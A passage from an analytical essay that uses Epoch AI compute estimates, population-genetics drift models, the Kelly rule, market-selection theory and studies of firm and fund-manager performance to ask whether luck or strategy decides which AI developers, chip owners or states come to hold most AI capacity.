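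The number would fall if one principal gained control of another. A merger between owners with shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ adds 2*s*₁*s*₂ to the index. If Google controlled Anthropic as well as DeepMind, the index would rise by 0.10, to 0.32, and the effective number would drop to 3.1. Google and Amazon each held stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. But Anthropic created a class of shares without general voting rights mainly for such business partners, so a large stake need not bring control. Mergers so far have had little effect on the count. SpaceX took over xAI, which became SpaceXAI, and later bought the coding company Cursor, but neither deal joined two of the five developers.

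Counting by state gives the smallest number. All five developers are American, so they would count as one principal if the United States government could command them. For chip owners, the effective number depends on which owners the government could command. It would be 1.1 if every owner outside China obeyed Washington, and 2.0 if only the five large American companies did and the remaining chips outside China were spread thinly among many other states. Both figures treat China as a single principal, although Epoch AI stresses that its Chinese category refers to companies based there, not to government ownership.

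| Who gives the final order | Capacity included | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, or those in control of them | Five American developers | 4.5 |
| Developers | The same five plus all Chinese-owned chips | 5.4 to 6.0 |
| Chip owners | Five largest owners | 4.1 |
| Chip owners | All AI chips | 7 to 8 |
| States | All AI chips | 1.1 to 2.0 |

For ordinary business decisions, counting by developer seems most realistic. American courts still limit what the government can demand. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an investor website's summary, lists an August 2026 ruling by a federal court in California that the Department of War's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. In a war or national emergency, the number of states could become the relevant count, and several principals would then become one even if chip ownership stayed the same.

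### How much did the developers' growth differ?

Epoch's estimates also give a first indication of the growth advantage δ and the relative volatility σ. The last column below is the natural logarithm of the growth factor.

| Developer | Median, December 2024 | Median, December 2025 | Growth factor | Logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7 | 1.74 |
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5 | 1.51 |
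| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0 | 1.39 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8 | 1.33 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0 | 1.11 |

The standard deviation of logarithmic growth across the five developers is 0.23. The typical difference between two of them is √2 times as large, or about 0.33. This happens to be close to the 30% volatility of the slow case, but it includes the effects of lasting differences in strategy and errors in the estimates as well as luck.

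Epoch's errors alone could account for all of the scatter in the growth figures. If its errors in the two years were independent, the five figures would scatter by about 0.36 even if every developer had grown at the same rate. The errors are probably somewhat correlated, which would reduce this figure. Still, the estimates depend heavily on the method. Epoch derives OpenAI's capacity from the electrical power of its data centres, which gives the growth factor of 4.5. An estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gives only 3.2. On the logarithmic scale, these two estimates differ by as much as the growth figures of two typical developers.

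Even perfect figures for two years wouldn't be enough to identify the better strategy with any confidence. An average of yearly differences over *T* years has a standard error of σ/√*T*. With a volatility of 30%, the error after two years is 21 percentage points, ten times the 2% advantage in the slow case. Reducing the error to half the advantage δ would take (2σ/δ)² years, which is 900 years in the slow case and 16 in the fast one. This is four times the crossover time, the time the better strategy needs to overtake luck.

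Epoch gives a 2023 figure for only one of the five, OpenAI, so growth for the other four can be measured over just one year. OpenAI's capacity grew by a factor of 3.7 in 2024 and 4.5 in 2025, but the 2023 figure is based on a disclosure of 0.2 gigawatts, which may have been anything from 0.15 to 0.25 before rounding.

Even a reliable difference in growth would not show what caused it. Anthropic's lead in the table might reflect better products, a willingness to take risks or lucky timing. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its growth in 2025 depended partly on earlier guesses about demand. A developer that overestimated demand would have grown just as fast at first.

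The five large chip owners also grew faster than everyone else. Their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, a growth advantage of about 21% a year. Some of their luck should average out across five companies, so this is somewhat better evidence of a lasting difference. But the advantage may come from their size and access to money, which smaller owners couldn't acquire by copying their strategies.

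Epoch has not yet published a comparable count of all five developers for 2026, but spending by Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that rapid growth has continued. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times its 2025 total.

### Why the effective number is only a stand-in

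The effective number, 4.5, describes how evenly owners share capacity on one date. It can't be used as the effective population size in the geneticists' formulas, because that quantity describes how fast chance changes the shares over time.

For a population of constant size *N*, Deffner and colleagues give the effective size as (*N* − 1)/*V*, where *V* is the variance in the number of offspring per individual. In cultural evolution, the offspring of someone who uses a practice are the people who learn it from them. Suppose five equal individuals leave 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 offspring. The variance is 0.4, and the effective size is 4/0.4, or 10. If one individual leaves all five offspring, the variance is 4 and the effective size is 1. The effective number of parents is 5 in both cases, because it depends only on the parents' starting shares.

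The developers' figures also show that the effective number can stay nearly constant while firms change rank. It was 4.6 at the end of 2024 and 4.5 a year later, but by Epoch's median estimates OpenAI had overtaken DeepMind and Anthropic had overtaken Meta in that time.

A count taken at a single date can also miss an earlier collapse. Deffner and colleagues imagine a population of 1,000 that fell to 10 individuals ten generations ago and then recovered. Its effective size is only about 92, far below that of a population that stayed at 500. Effective size here is an average that gives most weight to the smallest generations, when chance could eliminate many variants at once. Similarly, if a financial crash left only two AI developers and new firms later brought the number back to five, the new firms might all use strategies learned from the two survivors.

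*Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* describes a formula by Kimura and James Crow that shows why we can't infer the effective population size from diversity alone. When new variants appear as fast as drift removes old ones, the effective number of variants, a measure of diversity, is about 1 + 2*N*ₑμ, where *N*ₑ is the effective population size and μ is the chance that a transmission produces a new variant. An effective number of 4.5 could therefore come from an effective size of 17.5 with μ at 10%, or from one of 175 with μ at 1%. By analogy, the same concentration among AI owners could result from strong drift offset by many new entrants, or from weak drift with few new entrants.

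How long owners last also matters, and the index doesn't measure it. With five owners at a time, a century contains about ten replacements if each lasts fifty years, and about a hundred if each lasts five. A company may also outlive the people who set its strategy. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes Anthropic's provisions for the time after most of its founders have left, when directors will serve staggered three-year terms.

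Deffner and colleagues also emphasise that each cultural trait has its own effective population size. When many people learn from a few role models, the effective size is well below the number of people. If every AI developer copied its approach to reinvestment from the same leading firm but decided for itself how to treat rivals, the effective population would be much smaller for reinvestment than for treatment of rivals, so no single number of principals would be right for both.

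Finally, correlated luck reduces the effective number of owners, just as it does for holders of the same strategy. At a correlation of 0.25, 4.5 owners are equivalent to only 2.4 independent ones. Shared cloud providers are one likely source of correlation, since CoreWeave has contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most shocks would affect some groups of developers more than others. A shortage of Nvidia chips, for example, would hurt OpenAI more than DeepMind, which mainly uses Google's own chips.

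Shared investors also tie owners together. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. If Anthropic takes customers from DeepMind, Google recovers part of the loss through its Anthropic shares and Anthropic's payments for computing power, and can spend that money on more chips for DeepMind.

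## Does the principal with the highest average growth win?

The growth advantage δ compares two principals' logarithmic growth rather than their average growth. The principal with the higher average can still be likely to lose, because a percentage loss in one year is not fully offset by an equal percentage gain in another.

Suppose principal A's capacity doubles in a good year and shrinks by 40% in a bad one, while B's grows by 40% in a good year and stays the same in a bad one. If good and bad years are equally likely, A grows by an average of 30% a year and B by only 20%. But one good year and one bad year together multiply A's capacity by 2 × 0.6, or 1.2, and B's by 1.4 × 1, or 1.4. The equivalent constant yearly rate, called the geometric mean growth rate, is 9.5% for A and 18.3% for B. The principal with the higher geometric mean growth rate is likely to be ahead after many years.

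### How much growth volatility costs

Write *m* for a principal's mean growth and *v* for its own yearly volatility. Divide the year into *n* short periods, in each of which capacity grows by a small random proportion *x* with mean *m*/*n* and variance *v*²/*n*. The logarithm of capacity then rises by ln(1 + *x*), which is about *x* − *x*²/2. The average of *x*² is the variance plus the square of the mean, and over a short period the square of the mean is negligible. Each period therefore adds *m*/*n* − *v*²/(2*n*) on average, and the whole year adds

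*m* − *v*²/2.

Investors call the second term volatility drag. With a mean of 30% and a volatility of 70%, A's logarithmic growth is 0.30 − 0.49/2, or 5.5% a year. With a mean of 20% and a volatility of 20%, B's is 18%. (A does better in the two-outcome example because the formula assumes many small shocks instead of one big one a year.)

A's average remains higher all the same, as the results after 20 years show:

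| Capacity after 20 years, as a multiple of the start | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all possible runs of luck | 403 | 55 |
| Median | 3 | 37 |

A few extremely lucky runs account for nearly all of A's average, and A has only about a 6% chance of matching or exceeding it.

If A's and B's luck is independent, their relative volatility is √(0.49 + 0.04), or 73%. B's growth advantage is 12.5 percentage points, so the crossover from drift to selection comes after (0.73/0.125)², or about 34 years. From an equal start, B has a 78% chance of being ahead after 20 years and a 90% chance of reaching 99% of their combined capacity before A does. A's volatility lowers its growth but also lengthens the period in which luck can keep A ahead.

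How much volatility hurts a principal also depends on its size. A principal with a tiny share can gain far more of the total than it can lose, while one that already holds most of the total has little left to gain. Frank's formula for the expected change in a type's share includes this effect. For these two principals, it implies that A's share rises on average when it is below 26% and falls on average when it is above that. B still finishes ahead in most runs, and the early rise in A's average share comes from the minority in which A finishes ahead.

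### The Kelly rule

A principal that wants to grow as fast as possible has to decide how much risk to take. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, answered this question for a gambler who receives tips on ball games over an unreliable wire and can bet on them at even odds. Suppose the tips are right 60% of the time. Staking everything each time gives the highest average capital, since each bet gains 20% on average, but a single wrong tip ruins the gambler. Kelly found that the growth rate is highest when the gambler stakes a fraction of capital equal to the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong, which is 20% here.

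| Share of capital staked | Average gain per bet | Long-run logarithmic growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | certain ruin |

Doubling the stake from 20% to 40% doubles the average gain, yet the gambler's capital then slowly shrinks.

Principal A would grow faster if it invested less in its risky business. If it invests a fraction *f* of its resources and leaves the rest idle, its growth is *fm* − *f*²*v*²/2, which is highest at *f* = *m*/*v*². For A this fraction is 61%, and investing that much instead of everything raises its growth from 5.5% to 9.2% a year, which is still slower than B's.

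Kelly argued that in an endless game, a gambler who always stakes the best fraction of their money will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. He left open how the rule compares with strategies that vary the stake over time. In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman answered much of this question by proving that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth eventually outperforms any substantially different strategy, and comes close to minimising the expected time needed to reach a very large target.

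The economist Paul Samuelson objected that none of this determines what anyone should want. A strategy that almost certainly ends up ahead can still be the worse choice for someone who cares how far ahead or behind they might be. An owner who values every extra unit of capacity equally should prefer A's prospects to B's after both 20 and 200 years, because A's average is always higher. An owner who dreads losses may want to stake less than Kelly's fraction. Kelly had conceded part of the point, writing that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or rich.

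Samuelson's objection is about what an owner should choose, so it doesn't change the prediction about shares. Owners who maximise average capacity will usually end up with little of it, however good their reasons. But the objection does undermine the idea that sensible owners would all adopt the Kelly rule because it wins. Owners who value gains and losses differently could therefore keep using different strategies.

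The rule also applies only to those who can reinvest. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. His gains add up instead of multiplying, so he should choose the bet with the highest average payoff. A ministry whose AI budget parliament sets each year, regardless of last year's results, would be in a similar position. Volatility would harm it much less than it would harm a firm that grows by reinvesting its own returns.

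### When many share a strategy, volatility costs less

Biologists call it bet-hedging when a variant gives up some average success to make its success less variable. Frank warns that the geometric mean, which seems to explain why this can be an advantage, "misleads as often as it helps" as a guiding principle. When calculated from a single carrier's success, it ignores how luck averages out among carriers of the same variant.

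In the 1970s the geneticist John Gillespie worked out the two extreme cases. If all carriers of a variant have the same luck in a given generation, the penalty is half the variance in offspring number, whatever the size of the population. If every individual's luck is independent, the penalty is the variance divided by the population size, so it almost disappears in a large population. Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, combined the two results. If ρ is the correlation between the luck of two carriers in the same generation and *N* the population size, a variant's long-term fitness is approximately

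mean − ρ × variance/2 − (1 − ρ) × variance/*N*.

Schreiber's example is a species that experiences wet conditions half of the time and dry conditions the other half. A type that specialises in wet conditions has a fitness of 1 when it is wet and 0.6 when it is dry, for a mean of 0.8. A diversified type, three quarters of whose offspring are wet specialists and one quarter dry specialists, has a slightly lower mean of 0.794. If each individual encounters its own weather, the wet specialist wins in a population of any size. If all individuals share the same weather, the diversified type wins, because its long-term fitness falls only to 0.789 while the wet specialist's falls to 0.78. In a population of 500, the diversified type starts to win when the correlation between two individuals' weather reaches about 0.4.

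*Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze, Olson and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of population size in simulations. Each agent gambled once in its life, with an inherited probability of winning. Agents with a lower probability won a correspondingly larger prize, so every gamble had the same expected value. In populations of 100, the probability evolved to an average of 0.69 after 950 generations, compared with 0.5 if selection had favored no particular probability. Populations of 5,000 and 10,000 evolved a weak preference for safer gambles or none.

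The runs may have been too short to tell these last two apart. For a gamble with even odds, Gillespie's penalty is 1% in a population of 100 but 0.01% in a population of 10,000, and selection that weak needs about 10,000 generations to take effect. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because a penalty about half as large as Gillespie's best matched the simulations. When Hintze and colleagues divided 16,384 agents into 128 groups, the agents became as cautious as expected for the small size of their groups, even if many migrated. By analogy, if AI owners competed mainly within separate national markets, the number of owners in each market would matter more than the number worldwide.

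Biologists mostly ignored Gillespie's result for small populations, probably because they assumed that natural populations are large, as Lehmann and Balloux (2007) suggest in *Natural Selection on Fecundity Variance in Subdivided Populations*. AI owners, however, normally form a small population. Shpak points out in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number* that a larger population can reverse the outcome of selection, because it favours a type with both a higher mean and a higher variance.

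The strategies of A and B show how few owners there must be for such a reversal. Suppose each strategy has *n* equally large owners with independent luck. The variance of the strategy's total growth is then *v*²/*n*, and the drag is *v*²/(2*n*), which is Gillespie's penalty for a population of 2*n*.

| Holders of each strategy | Growth of A's strategy | Growth of B's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 18.0% |
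| 2 | 17.8% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 21.8% | 19.3% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 27.6% | 19.8% |

The cautious strategy grows faster when each strategy has one or two holders, but the risky one grows faster when each has three or more, even though the strategies themselves are unchanged. If luck has a correlation of 0.25 among holders of the same strategy, the risky strategy needs four holders to grow faster. Above a correlation of about 0.44, it never grows as fast as the cautious one, however many holders it has.

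These growth rates last only while the holders stay roughly equal in size. At A's volatility, one holder can easily have seven times the capacity of another after four years, and the strategy's growth then gradually falls back towards 5.5%. A risky strategy would keep the benefit of having many holders only if something repeatedly spread capacity among them, such as spin-offs, new entrants or subsidies for the losers.

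### Do markets select the best investors?

In economics, Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition retains the firms that make profits, whether through foresight or luck. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, writing that firms that behave as if they were rationally maximising their returns prosper and expand, while others lose resources and survive only with outside help (quoted in Leoni (2008), *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit*). Applied to investors, this became the market selection hypothesis, which holds that those with accurate beliefs gradually take wealth from everyone else. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, consider it a mistake to credit Friedman with this version.

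Lawrence Blume and David Easley first tested the idea mathematically in 1992, using a model that fixed the share of wealth investors save. Among investors who save equally, selection favours those who follow something like the Kelly rule, and an investor with correct beliefs but a different attitude to risk can lose out. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) let investors decide how much to save. Under certain conditions, attitude to risk then no longer affects who survives, and survival depends only on how accurate an investor's beliefs are and how patient the investor is. Economists express patience as a discount factor, the weight someone gives to consumption next year relative to this year.

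The main condition is that markets are complete, meaning people can bet on or insure against every possible event. Any two investors with the same beliefs and patience then insure each other in a way that keeps either from falling steadily behind, even if one is much more afraid of risk.

*The Market Organism* describes how accurate beliefs win in the simplest case. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in each period. One trader knows this, another believes the chance is 50%, and each divides their investments between the two outcomes according to their beliefs. The ratio of the informed trader's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when the event happens and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, when it doesn't. These are the same odds and factors as in the best of the bets above, so the informed trader gains 2.0% per period on average, with a standard deviation of about 20%,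 and the crossover comes at about 97 periods. Even when a trader is wrong by ten percentage points about something important, it therefore takes nearly a hundred independent events for the error to outweigh luck. That is 24 years if the events are quarterly, and it may be centuries if they are major decisions about a new generation of AI chips.

Patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. Blume and Easley rank traders by a survival index, the logarithm of the discount factor minus a measure of how far their beliefs are from the truth. In the example, the mistaken trader's error lowers its index by 0.020. If that trader has a discount factor of 0.99 and the informed one has 0.96, their indices are −0.030 and −0.041, and the mistaken trader eventually owns almost everything. Among AI owners, a strong preference for reinvesting over spending could likewise matter more than good judgement.

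The theorem also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. Blume and Easley say the result still holds if resources grow slowly but may fail if they grow too quickly. AI developers' computing power grew so fast in 2025 that this assumption fits them poorly at present.

The result depends even more on complete markets. Without them, Blume and Easley show, attitudes to risk matter again and the market can favour a trader with wrong beliefs. In what they call their most compelling example, an overly optimistic trader saves too much and ends up dominating the market, and nobody can profit enough from the mistake to stop it. AI owners are closer to this case than to complete markets, because no developer can fully insure itself against a failed research programme and no state can buy cover against an export ban. An owner who overestimates the returns to computing power,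 and so keeps building, could outgrow better-informed rivals if the mistake never bankrupts it.

Selection also depends on competition. In Leoni's model, a monopolist with wrong beliefs earns less than it could but stays profitable indefinitely, unless its beliefs are extremely wrong. Its profits shrink towards zero only if a competitor with accurate predictions enters the market. A sole owner of most AI capacity could therefore go on making bad decisions for a long time, because no rival would be there to take capacity from it.

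### Extreme concentration without any difference in ability

Traders in Blume and Easley's market can be equally fit, meaning they tie for the highest survival index, but hold different beliefs. When they do, those with the most extreme beliefs each spend a lasting fraction of the time with nearly all of the economy's consumption and another lasting fraction with almost none. If more than three events are possible in each period, a trader whose beliefs lie between those of the others can vanish despite being just as fit.

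The log-ratio model leads to concentration even more directly, because luck alone tends to widen the gap in capacity between two equally good principals. The table gives the chance that either one holds more than 90% of their combined capacity. A relative volatility of 99% corresponds to two independent owners who both follow A's risky strategy.

| Years since an equal start | Relative volatility 30% | Relative volatility 99% |
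|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 48% |
| 25 | 14% | 66% |
| 100 | 46% | 82% |

In 2014 the economists Ricardo and Robert Fernholz proved a general version of this result. In their model, households live forever, are equally patient and able, and face investment risks that they can't insure against. Nothing redistributes wealth between them. Over time, wealth becomes concentrated entirely at the top, although no household has any lasting advantage. A very unequal distribution is therefore no evidence of differences in ability. Finding out whether real fortunes differ only by luck would require measuring the returns of wealthy investors.

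The physicists Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, asked what could hold such a process back. In their model, everyone has the same average return and the same volatility *v*, and their luck is independent. Each person also spends a fixed proportion *J* of their wealth per year on what others produce. If everyone trades with everyone else, the proportion of people with more than a given large amount of wealth *W* falls in proportion to 1/*W*^α, where

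α = 1 + 2*J*/*v*².

Trade raises α, which makes the distribution of wealth more even, while volatility lowers α. With an illustrative volatility of 14% and spending of 1% a year, α is 2, and rich and poor take about a century to change places. Because α always exceeds 1, no small group can permanently hold a large part of the wealth of a very large population. *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* (2026) confirms that wealth stays spread out in this version of the model, even though the distribution is broad.

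If people trade with only a few partners, however, α can fall below 1. A handful of people then hold a substantial part of all wealth, no matter how large the population is. Bouchaud and Mézard measure this with the sum of squared shares, the same index that gives the effective number of principals. Its average value is 1 − α, so when α is 0.5, wealth is as concentrated on average as if two people owned everything in equal shares. In simulations with four trading partners per person, α fell below 1 when *J* was below about 0.15*v*². Preventing this takes trade of about 0.3% of wealth a year at a volatility of 14%, and more than 7% at a volatility of 70%.

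The threshold comes from a model of a large population, so it can't predict shares among five AI owners. The mechanism should still apply to them, since payments such as Anthropic's to its cloud providers spread one owner's luck to others. If obedient AI let each owner design its own chips, generate its own power and make whatever else it needs, these payments would shrink and luck would concentrate capacity faster.

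Taxes can have the same effect as trade. In Bouchaud and Mézard's model, an income tax makes the distribution of wealth more even, especially if the state distributes the proceeds to everyone. A wealth tax does so only if the state redistributes enough of the proceeds. Adding a wealth tax to an income tax makes the distribution less even if the state redistributes none of the wealth tax.

Fernholz and Fernholz likewise found that redistribution is what keeps the distribution of wealth stable. Their definition of redistribution includes both taxes and limits on what one generation passes to the next. Neither model includes sudden political losses, which could break up a large holding in a single year. Without such losses, the capacity of firms and states would be more exposed to this kind of concentration than private fortunes are, because firms and states have no heirs to divide it among.

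## How much of the past success of firms and investors was luck?

With several years of results from many firms or investors, researchers can estimate how much of their success was luck. Luck that differs from year to year tends to average out, while a lasting advantage does not. If each year's luck is independent of the last, the variance of average results across firms is

variance of skill + (variance of yearly luck) / (number of years).

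"Skill" in this formula means anything that raises a firm's results year after year, whether or not its managers deserve credit for it.

Suppose skill varies across firms with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points of yearly return, luck has a standard deviation of 20 points a year, and the records cover ten years. Skill then contributes 4 to the variance in average returns and luck contributes 400/10, or 40, so skill explains 4/44, or about 9%, of that variance. The best record among a thousand firms would be about 21 points a year above the mean. If skill and luck are both normally distributed, the best estimate of that firm's skill is 9% of this, or about 2 points above the mean.

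Skill would explain half of the differences after (20/2)² = 100 years. The crossover time for a typical pair of firms is also 100 years, because the gaps in skill and in luck between two randomly chosen firms are both √2 times the corresponding spreads, so their ratio is the same.

The same calculation can be used to estimate skill from the observed spread in returns. The economist John Cochrane's notes on mutual funds explain that if returns have a standard deviation of σ from period to period, luck alone should make average returns over *T* periods vary across funds by σ/√*T*. Any wider spread is evidence of skill. In the example, luck alone would produce a spread of 6.3 points, and luck and skill together produce 6.6, so an estimate of skill depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers. The method can't estimate skill for the five AI developers, because errors in Epoch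 AI's estimates could account for all of the spread in their growth.

### Lasting differences in profit

The data on ordinary firms' profits are far better. In *How much does industry matter?*, Rumelt (1991) studied return on assets, which is a year's profit divided by the assets used to earn it. He used reports that American manufacturers filed with the Federal Trade Commission on each of their lines of business from 1974 to 1977. The larger of his two samples covered 2,810 businesses belonging to 463 corporations, according to *Does Corporate Strategy Matter?* (Bowman and Helfat, 2001). Rumelt separated lasting differences between industries, parent corporations and individual businesses from temporary changes during the four years.

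His finding that industries and parent corporations matter little prompted many replications. *On the Matter of How Much Industry Matters* (Wang and Coff, 2022) reviews them. *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?* (McGahan and Porter, 1997) examines 12,296 businesses outside finance between 1981 and 1994. *How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?* (Vanneste, 2017) averages the results of 18 samples, six of them from outside the United States.

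| Share of the variance in yearly profit rates | Rumelt, larger sample | McGahan and Porter | Vanneste, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between industries | 4% | 19% | 8% |
| Lasting differences between parent corporations | 2% | 4% | 14% |
| Lasting differences between individual businesses | 44% | 32% | 36% |

The three columns differ on how much of the variance industries and parents explain, but in each one lasting differences add up to roughly half. The spread in lasting profitability is then about as large as the spread from a single year's luck, so the crossover comes after about one year. Over ten years, lasting differences would explain 91% of the variation in average profits, compared with 9% in the first example.

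If the same were true of growth in AI capacity, selection would overtake luck almost immediately. But luck that fades slowly can look like a lasting difference when the record is short. Suppose no business has any lasting advantage, and 64% of each year's luck carries over to the next. Results one year apart then have a correlation of 0.64, results two years apart 0.41 and results three years apart 0.26. Four annual results contain three pairs that are one year apart, two that are two years apart and one that is three years apart, so the average correlation is 0.50. A method that treats each year's luck as independent would attribute 50% of the variance to lasting differences that don't exist.

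McGahan and Porter's data span more than a decade, which should help to separate luck from other causes of success, but their sample of 58,132 annual results averages fewer than five per business.

A firm's capacity also depends on factors other than profit, including how much lenders and shareholders will provide, the price of equipment and whether big projects finish on time. Suppose lasting profitability and yearly luck in profits each have a spread of 5 points, the firm reinvests all its profits, and these other factors add independent luck of 30 points a year. Total luck is then √(5² + 30²), or 30.4 points, and the crossover moves from one year to 37 years. The 30 points is illustrative, but AI developers that depend on outside investors probably have more of this kind of luck than an established manufacturer does.

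Even a real and lasting difference in profit may come from a business's peculiar history, such as the order in which it happened to learn things (Bowman and Helfat), rather than from a strategy that others could adopt. Vanneste likewise warns that these "effects" are only deviations from an average. Measuring what an owner contributes would require knowing how the same business would have done under a different owner.

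### Does the advantage belong to the firm or to its leader?

If a principal is a person, the firm's record matters less than how much its performance changes when someone else takes charge. Bowman and Helfat summarise several older studies of this question. In one, published in 1978, Weiner followed 193 manufacturers from 1956 to 1974, with an average of 2.8 chief executives per firm. Differences between firms explained 46% of the variance in return on sales, industry explained 21%, and differences between successive chief executives explained 9%.

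Some of that 9% is probably luck too. Even if two chief executives had no influence, their average results would differ because they served in different years. After Weiner removed the effects of year, industry and firm, 31% of the variance remained. Nineteen annual results allow 18 independent comparisons within a firm, of which 1.8 are between chief executives. If every firm had a complete record and luck was independent from year to year, differences between chief executives would therefore account for a tenth of the remaining variance by chance alone, or about 3% of the total.

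On the other hand, Weiner counted the leader's contribution last, which credited the firm with any effect the two shared. A founder who built a profitable company and ran it throughout would have no measured effect as a leader. For AI developers still run by their founders, the comparison can't yet separate the firm's effect from the founder's. For older organisations, the results suggest that much of the advantage would survive a change of leader, which selection among long-lived firms requires.

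### Winning streaks among identical firms

Luck can also produce long periods of success even when each year's results are independent of the last, because gains accumulate and a large lead takes many small reversals to undo. If two identical principals grow by independent random steps, there is a 41% chance that one of them leads for more than 90% of a long contest, and only a 13% chance that each leads for between 40% and 60% of it.

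Denrell (2004), in *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, applied this property of random walks to profits. In his model, firms decide how much to produce, and their costs rise and fall at random. A firm whose costs happen to fall can have lower costs than its rivals for a long time, and so earn more, even if no firm was better at the start. Denrell concludes that persistent profits aren't necessarily strong evidence of earlier differences between firms.

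His mechanism could do more than disguise luck as skill. In the log-ratio model, a lucky year raises a principal's capacity but leaves its future growth rate alone. A lucky discovery that permanently lowers the cost of training AI systems would raise the growth rate as well. Suppose the difference in growth between two principals shifts at random by η each year, and that every shift is permanent. The luck in the logarithm of their ratio then has a standard deviation of about

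η*T*^(3/2)/√3.

This increases faster than δ*T*, the contribution of a constant advantage. With δ at 2% and η at 1 percentage point, luck starts out smaller than the advantage, equals it after 3(δ/η)², or 12, years and is twice as large after 48. The outcome would then depend less on strategy as time passed. This is an extreme case, since real advantages rarely last forever because rivals copy discoveries and patents expire. But it shows that selection isn't guaranteed to overtake drift even in the very long run.

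In *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012) ranked American companies by performance from 1965 to 2008 and compared them with a benchmark in which no firm has a lasting advantage of its own. The benchmark allows for some persistence, because it assumes that a firm's rank next year depends only on its rank this year, with the same odds for every firm at that rank.

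Allowing for persistence greatly raises the expected number of long winning streaks. If the top tenth of firms were drawn afresh each year, a given firm's chance of being in it ten years in a row would be one in ten billion. If a firm in the top tenth instead had, say, a 60% chance of staying for another year, the chance would be 10% × 0.6⁹, or about one in a thousand. Among 5,000 firms, about five would then be in the top tenth for all ten years purely because good results tend to last a little while.

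Henderson and colleagues found more long-term winners than their benchmark for chance predicts, but chance of that kind still produces enough false winners to fool many observers. *Lucky or Good?* (2010), a blog post about an earlier version of the research, reports that 45 of 865 firms with at least 11 years of data reached the top tenth five or more times. If every firm had an independent 10% chance each year, two or three would do so by luck in exactly 11 years, and about 37 would in 20 years. A list of successful firms is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many years each had to succeed in.

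*Sustained competitive advantage* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2002) followed 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years and also found that lasting success is rare. Only a very small minority outperformed the rest, and very rarely for long. This is consistent with the large share of variance that Rumelt and others attribute to lasting differences, because those studies count every stable difference, including the one between a mediocre business and a bad one. Selection of a single dominant owner depends instead on who stays at the very top.

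### Fund managers

Investors offer a cleaner test than manufacturers because anyone can compare their returns with those of a similar portfolio that needs no judgement. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, did this for actively managed American share funds from 1984 to 2006, an average of 1,308 funds at a time. They measured each fund's alpha, its average return beyond that of passive investments with the same market exposure. Then they simulated 10,000 histories in which each fund's returns fluctuated much as they really had, but its true alpha was zero.

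Before fees, the real funds' alphas were somewhat more spread out than the simulated ones. True alphas with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year would account for the extra spread, and values from 0.75% to 1.75% are plausible. Fewer than 16% of managers would then beat the passive alternative by more than 1.25% a year, and only about 2% by more than 2.5%. Fama and French concluded that most if not all funds had a negative true alpha after fees.

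Assuming that a fund's yearly luck relative to its passive alternative is 6%, skill would matter as much as luck after (6/1.25)², or about 23, years. The plausible range for alpha gives 12 to 64 years. Most funds would need a record as long as a manager's career to reach that point.

*Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) suggests that Fama and French may have underestimated skill because of how their simulations treated funds with short histories. The simulations drew the same random calendar months for every fund, so a fund with 23 months of returns could end up with as few as 11 in a simulated history. Very short histories produce extreme results more often, which makes luck look more powerful than it is and hides good managers. An earlier study by Kosowski and colleagues found skill too readily. After correcting the simulations, Harvey and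 Liu got results between those of the two earlier studies.

Another method sorts funds into skilled, unskilled and neither. It had classified 75% of funds as neither and only 0.6% as skilled, meaning that they beat the market after fees. But *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* shows that the method wrongly classifies 65% of funds with a true alpha of plus or minus 2% as having zero alpha, because luck obscures differences of that size. Failing to find skill is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The same caution applies to AI owners, whose records are much shorter.

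Fund managers are also unusual competitors because they all buy the same shares at the same public prices, so one manager can beat the passive return before costs only at the expense of other active investors. An AI developer can gain from an improvement that nobody else can buy, and its lasting advantages could be much larger than 1.25% a year.

### Large fortunes

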